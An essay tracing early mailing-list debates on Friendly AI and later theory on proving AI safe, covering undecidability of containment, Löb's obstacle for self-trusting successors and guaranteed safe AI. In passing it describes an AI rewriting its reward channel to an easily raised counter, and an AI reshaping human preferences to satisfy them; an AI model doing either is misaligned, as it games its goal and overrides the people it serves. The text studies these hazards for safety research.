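A goal that depends on people's minds creates a new danger, because the AI might alter those minds. Yudkowsky wrote on SL4 in June that an AI whose goal was to satisfy human preferences would alter people to make them easily satisfied. He proposed that the AI instead treat its own decisions as an approximation to what humanity, extrapolated in this way, would decide. Humanity would presumably not decide to have its preferences replaced with easier ones. This is an improvement, but it works only if the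 AI has a correct account of how to get from a human brain to a decision that the person would endorse, and Yudkowsky said he was not sure how to define that step formally.

Hibbard doubted that the extrapolation would converge, because a prediction gives a range of possible futures and there may be no single volition that fits all of them. Yudkowsky had planned for the AI to stop if the extrapolation failed, but Hibbard asked how that would prevent other people from building a superintelligence by other means. Rogers's race argument leads to the same question, because an AI that shuts itself down safely does not stop its rivals.

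James called Yudkowsky's approach reasonable but did not know whether it was optimal, "for whatever 'optimal' means". He was not satisfied that he had a proper grip on the problem. Yudkowsky said he wasn't satisfied with his own grip either, and knew of specific parts where it was slipping. Nine days before Metaqualia's reply, the institute's bulletin had reported "strong progress with a formal theory of Friendliness".

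### Metaqualia's translation

Metaqualia asked why all this needed the label "beyond human comprehension". The phrase is not in any of the quoted lines, so it probably came from the introduction to the missing post. Under each remark Metaqualia put a paraphrase, rendering James's question about decidability as "Very hard problem, wondering if there is a solution after all" and his admission that he had no thoughts yet as "dunno".

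This is partly fair as a complaint about style. The smiley-face example and the rule that the AI should not second-guess people when things get too complex lose little in Metaqualia's version. But some paraphrases lose content, since "undecidable" does not just mean "very hard". Metaqualia also described the plan for a provable invariant as a plan for a system that will "necessarily and deterministically" arrive at its goal. Yudkowsky had told James that nobody can prove that a system will do this, since the outcome depends on the world outside the machine.

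Yudkowsky had defined the AI's goal as the goal content of human brains. Metaqualia's best objection was a parenthetical remark, "if we knew what that goal content was". Yudkowsky's plan did not require the programmers to know it, since the AI was supposed to find out. But they would have to know what counts as finding it, and neither man had an exact definition.

### Four problems

In January 2005, Yudkowsky (2005) explained more exactly in *Technical definitions of FAI* what a proof of friendliness would involve. A technical definition of friendliness would be an invariant that one can prove a recursively self-improving AI obeys. He divided the work into four problems, each of which corresponds to a doubt James had raised.

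| Problem in January 2005 | Nearest doubt from James in May 2004 |
|---|---|
| Specify a class of invariants that a self-improving AI can provably stay within | Whether a correct initial state is generally decidable |
| Given an invariant, design an AI that proves it obeys it | Whether any implementation can be provably safe |
| Find a verifiable way to translate a human intention into an invariant | Whether the invariant constrains behaviour correctly in all cases |
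| Intend something good | What "optimal" means |

The last match is loose because James applied "optimal" to Yudkowsky's approach, not to an AI's aims. The other matches do not show that James influenced the list either. Yudkowsky had used the mannequins against Hibbard in 2003, and his May 2004 essay had already divided the subject into keeping an invariant, choosing something nice to do, and finding a framework for invariants that does not wipe out humanity.

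In that essay he had called the first of these tasks "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint". By October 2004 it looked less straightforward. SL4 members were then discussing the Gödel Machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. Yudkowsky pointed out that before such a machine could replace the part of itself that checks proofs, it would apparently have to prove that everything the new checker would ever accept is true.

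Goertzel suggested a weaker condition, that whatever the new checker accepts is either true or something the old one would have accepted. The new checker could then inherit the old one's errors but not add its own. Yudkowsky considered separating changes to the checker from all other changes, but Wei Dai thought this unnecessary if the builders chose the first checker's axioms carefully. In the January message, Yudkowsky acknowledged that the AI's proof might depend on an assumption, such as the consistency of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers.

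Hibbard objected that the plan did not account for Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic contains true statements that cannot be proved within it. He added, following the physicist Roger Penrose, that an AI based on such a system would be less capable than humans. But the statement a builder needs to prove need not be one of the unprovable ones, and the builder can design the AI so that it isn't. Penrose's argument assumes that people can see that the formal system is consistent, and they can be wrong about that. Hibbard had a stronger objection when he complained that the institute had published no details of its proof.

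The third problem worried Yudkowsky most in January, and he illustrated it with AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent. Suppose someone builds a self-improving version and proves that it will always maximise its "reward channel", by which the builder means a big green button attached to the machine. The AI might alter the channel to refer to an internal counter that it can easily increase. The counter still fits the formal definition of the reward channel, so the theorem remains true, but the builder has "proved something unhelpful". Even if the AI left the channel alone, it would rearrange everything within its reach to keep the reward at its maximum, without regard for human lives.

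Yudkowsky wanted the AI to check its programmers as well as its code. It would model them as fallible people whose decisions were among its causes, and would report anything in the process that a human being would call a mistake. He hoped for near certainty about the transistors and "say, 90%" about the match between intention and design. The overall guarantee would then be no better than about 90 per cent, however good the proof about the code. The method also requires the AI to know what people would call a mistake, and the programmers might specify that wrongly. For this reason, Yudkowsky wanted the checking procedure to check itself too, and wrote that he was still trying to figure out how.

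## 2005 to 2026: what theory says about proving an AI safe

In 2004 "James" doubted whether the correctness of an AI's starting state was "even generally decidable". No algorithm can decide this for every possible program, and the proof takes only a few steps.

### The halting problem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021) that no procedure can take any program and its input and always answer correctly, in finite time, whether running the program will harm people. Suppose such a procedure existed. For any program T and any input, one could write a new program that runs T on that input in isolation and then, if T halts, does something harmful. The new program would harm people exactly if T halts, so the procedure would settle whether T halts. Since T could be any program, this would solve the halting problem,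 which Turing proved cannot be solved.

The same proof works for any other forbidden act, such as replacing one's own supergoal. So no procedure can decide, for every self-modifying program, whether it will keep its supergoal.

Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no single procedure works for every program, and concluded that nobody can contain a superintelligence because it could simulate any program. The theorem does not show that any particular machine is impossible to prove safe, even one that can run arbitrary programs. A web browser runs programs from strangers' websites, and its makers can stop those programs from deleting files by giving them no instruction that does so. The proof relies on this kind of confinement by assuming that the program T can do no harm while it runs. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) also argues that powerful AI cannot be contained, but acknowledges that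 the result holds "only for arbitrary programs".

A builder can therefore write a program and its safety proof together, and refuse to run any program without one. This policy rejects some safe programs, but the builder doesn't need a way to decide whether every program is safe. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this argument and objected that such verification is available only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, whereas a superintelligence would use a general-purpose language and take the state of the world as its input. But a general-purpose language doesn't prevent verification. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system written in C, meets its specification. The state of the world is a more serious problem, because a proof that an AI does no harm needs an exact description of harm.

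### The dispute over Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem extends the halting result to many other questions about the function a program computes, meaning which output it gives for each input. If some programs compute functions with a certain property and others do not, no general procedure can tell which programs are which. The introductory article *Rice's Theorem* points out that no general procedure can therefore check whether code is free of bugs. Alfonseca and colleagues inferred that nobody could reliably recognise a superintelligent program either.

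Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, rejected this inference. Two programs can compute the same function at very different speeds, since useless loops slow a program down without changing its answers. Fox thinks intelligence depends partly on speed, because people would have been less impressed by ChatGPT if it had taken a year to write each reply. He says the same of morality, because a self-driving bus full of schoolchildren must not deliberate for an hour when it has a second to choose its path. If so, these traits are not properties of the function alone, and Rice's theorem does not apply to them.

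Fox grants that containment is undecidable if only the outputs matter. But he also wants a contained machine not to leak secrets while it works, for example by writing one into memory where an observer could read it and then erasing it. Rice's theorem no longer applies with this added requirement, and Fox regards the question as open, though he suspects that containment is still undecidable.

He is right about Rice's theorem, but the main proof by Alfonseca and colleagues doesn't use it. They reduce the halting problem directly to the question about harm, and a similar reduction works even for machines that always answer promptly. Take any program T and build an AI that responds to a question of n characters by running T for n steps. If T halts within those steps, the AI does the forbidden act, and otherwise it gives a harmless reply. The AI never takes long relative to the length of the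 question, yet some question will make it do the forbidden act if and only if T halts. So no procedure can decide, for every fast machine, whether it is safe on all questions.

### Finite machines

These proofs allow unlimited memory or questions of unlimited length, but a real computer limits both. In October 2009 SL4 members debated whether this matters. John K Clark, who had argued with Rogers about finite state machines in 2000, apparently thought that Turing's result counted against minds with fixed goals, since they could get stuck in infinite loops. Powell (2009), in *Alan Turing's results are profound, but not relevant here*, replied that a mind that keeps trying the same thing forever "isn't a 'fixed goal mind', it's a moron". A mind can notice that it is making no progress and try another method without changing its goal.

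Powell also summarised a proof that halting is decidable for a computer with finite memory. If the computer has N possible states and nothing outside affects it, then within N + 1 steps it will either stop or return to an earlier state. If it returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same loop forever. An observer who watches for a forbidden act during those steps therefore learns whether the computer will ever perform it.

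But N is enormous. One kilobyte of memory has 8,192 bits, so it can be in 2^8192 states, or about 10^2466. A checker that had examined 10^18 states a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36 of them. Powell thought he could make the method practical by splitting a program into small functions that each use a few megabytes, leaving "terabytes or less" of states to check. But he had mistakenly squared the number of bits instead of raising two to that power. For one megabyte, squaring gives about 70 trillion, while the actual number of states has about 2.5 million digits.

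Splitting the program into parts is still a good idea, because a proof about each part can replace listing every state. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, too many for anyone to test, but a short proof that each column adds and carries correctly covers every pair.

Finite memory also helps less if the AI can keep adding more, as Yudkowsky expected. Its builders would want to know that it is safe at every size. The earlier program, which runs T and then does something forbidden, will do the forbidden thing at some memory size exactly when T halts, because T needs only a finite amount of memory if it halts. Whether such a program is safe at every finite size is therefore undecidable, although the question is decidable for each size separately.

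### Trusting a successor

Yudkowsky's plan avoided the general question by having each version of the AI prove that the next one obeys the invariant. The obstacle to this plan is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It states that a formal system S strong enough for arithmetic, such as Peano arithmetic, can prove "if S proves P, then P is true" only if S can also prove P itself.

The proof uses a sentence L that means "if S proves L, then P". Suppose S proves "if S proves P, then P".

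1. Reasoning inside S, assume that S proves L. Then S also proves that it proves L, because it can check its own proofs.
2. From L and the fact that S proves L, S can derive P. So S proves P, and by the supposition P is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 show, inside S, that if S proves L, then P. But that is L itself, so S has proved L.
4. S can verify that it has proved L, and therefore it proves P.

Suppose an AI acts only when it has proved in S that the action is safe, and it is designing a more intelligent successor that follows the same rule. It can't foresee the successor's actions, so it tries to prove in general that any action S proves safe is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this about a given action only if it can already prove that the action is safe. It would have to check each of the successor's actions in advance, which removes most of the reason to build a more intelligent successor.

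Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this "Löbian obstacle" in 2013, and researchers have found several partial ways around it. In one, the first AI uses a formal system strong enough to prove that a slightly weaker system is sound. The second AI uses that weaker system, and each later AI uses a weaker one still. With a thousand such systems, the AI can replace itself about a thousand times, but each version can prove less than the one before.

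Another approach replaces certainty with probability. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. They proved that it comes to trust its later probabilities in a precise sense. Löb's theorem concerns proof, so it doesn't prevent this. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and Yudkowsky had told James he wanted an invariant that holds deductively, not just probably.

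A builder can also avoid the obstacle by never replacing the proof checker. The AI may rewrite everything else, but it has to submit each change or action to the original checker with a proof. The AI does not have to trust its successor's reasoning, since the checker examines it line by line. However, the AI can never adopt a stronger proof system or do anything for which it lacks a proof in the original one. This could severely limit an AI that has to act quickly in an uncertain world.

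### Arguments from complexity

An AI can pass its goals to a more capable successor only if it can build one. In *Is there a model for RSI?* (June 2008), Mahoney asked SL4 for a simulation in which agents work out for themselves how to become more intelligent, without an outside test to select the best. One argument he listed against recursive self-improvement (RSI) was that a machine cannot output another machine of greater algorithmic (Kolmogorov) complexity.

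Peter de Blanc refuted the claim with his machine that copies itself and adds one to a model number. Complexity rises with each copy, but very slowly. Specifying the millionth copy takes only the description of the first machine and the number one million, which is about 20 bits. McCabe agreed that the counterexample was correct but thought it missed the point. He cited a theorem that the complexity of a program's output can exceed that of the program and its input together by at most a small constant, and he did not think it mattered for AGI. He wrote that a billion PCs are not much more complex than one PC but can be far more useful.

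That November, Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* stated that no closed system without a source of true randomness can increase its Kolmogorov complexity. This is compatible with de Blanc's argument. De Blanc's whole series of machines is no more complex than the first, which generates all the others, but a single later machine is more complex because describing it also requires specifying its place in the series. Yudkowsky likewise argued that if the laws of physics generate the universe, describing the Earth takes far more information than describing the entire universe, because one must also specify where the Earth is.

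He denied that any of this limits self-improvement, since complexity and ability differ. Random bits make a system more complex without improving its mathematics, while a very short program could simulate a universe in which civilisations arise and do mathematics for aeons. But he acknowledged one real limit, that a program can correctly settle the halting problem for all machines up to a given size only if that size is at most the program's own complexity plus a small constant. A simple overseer therefore can't judge every program as complex as a powerful AI. It may still be able to check a proof about one of them, because that only requires going through the proof's steps.

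Rogers had used complexity to make a different argument on the Extropians list in 2001. In May he wrote that a small enough predictor facing a complex enough problem provably does no better than a coin flip. In November he added that it can do worse because of aliasing, in which too few samples of a process create a false pattern. For example, a wagon wheel on film can seem to turn backwards, and someone relying only on the film will be wrong about its direction every time.

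In the November message, Rogers also connected this mathematics to control. He was convinced that a linear increase in an AI's memory exponentially increases the size of the model it can handle with the same accuracy. He inferred that the gap between "dumb-but-useful AI" and superintelligent AI might be small enough to cross by accident, so controlling a system's effective intelligence "may be very difficult". This sounds like the "cliff of general capability" in his 2004 message and may be part of the technical argument he left out there.

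He gave no derivation in the message. Each extra bit doubles the number of states a memory can be in, but a machine with more states does not necessarily predict better. Neural networks have generally needed large increases in size for modest gains in predictive accuracy, which counts against a general law of this kind. But they sometimes gain particular abilities suddenly as they grow, so his practical worry could be right even if the mathematics is wrong.

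In December 2000 Goertzel replied on SL4 to an unnamed poster who used the theory of prediction for finite state machines and cited people's inability to produce random sequences. The poster was probably Rogers, who used both on the Extropians list two weeks later. Goertzel objected that the theory gives the best possible prediction under idealised assumptions, whereas real minds get "pretty good" results with very little time and memory.

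If small predictors can't predict what large machines will do, people can't keep an AI safe by forecasting its behavior. They may still be able to prove something about it. For example, hardly anyone can predict the next move of a strong chess program, but its programmers can prove that it will never make an illegal one.

### What to prove

Nobody has defined an unfriendly act as exactly as the rules of chess define an illegal move. The physicist Max Tegmark took up this problem, the third of Yudkowsky's four, in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He gave the example of an AI that is built to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven and then discovers that there are no souls. Its goal would no longer mean anything. Other goals stated in human terms could also lose their meaning as the AI learns more. Goals stated in physical quantities, such as energy or entropy, would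 stay well defined, but Tegmark saw no reason to think that people would survive an AI's pursuit of any of them. He knew of no final goal that was both definable and desirable.

His argument applies to goals for the whole future of the universe, but a proof of safety can cover less than that. In 2024 Tegmark joined Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others in proposing *guaranteed safe AI*. Its builders would write a mathematical model of the world and a specification of acceptable effects, then require a proof that the AI's actions meet the specification, or at least a bound on the probability that they do not. This could work well for a controller in a power station, where engineers know the physics and can list the dangerous states. It is much harder for an AI that talks to people, because nobody has a reliable mathematical model of how a conversation will affect someone's actions.

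Yampolskiy's *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is more pessimistic. He accepts that programmers can fully verify a program that plays noughts and crosses, but argues that for a recursively self-improving superintelligence the best anyone can hope for is "safer AI", which he doesn't consider safe enough. He points out that nobody has proved that the control problem is solvable even in principle. But this doesn't prove that it is unsolvable, and he quotes Yudkowsky's reply to people who declare Friendly AI impossible, which is that their claim covers every design anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it.

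Proving current systems safe is difficult because researchers don't know how to express "harmless" as a condition on a neural network's numbers. Undecidability isn't the obstacle, since a typical language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each piece of text it produces, and that computation is certain to stop. Researchers can already prove some narrow facts about smaller networks, such as that small changes to a particular image won't change how the network classifies it.

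AI can also write machine-checked proofs, which should reduce the time and labor they take. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, taking between a few minutes and three days on each. It wrote its proofs in the language of the proof checker Lean, which verifies every step, so nobody has to trust AlphaProof. Faster proofs would also help a careful project in the kind of race Rogers described, where rivals can get ahead while the project works on its proofs. But people had translated the Olympiad problems into formal language before AlphaProof began work on them, and nobody has yet written down the theorem that a Friendly AI would have to satisfy.
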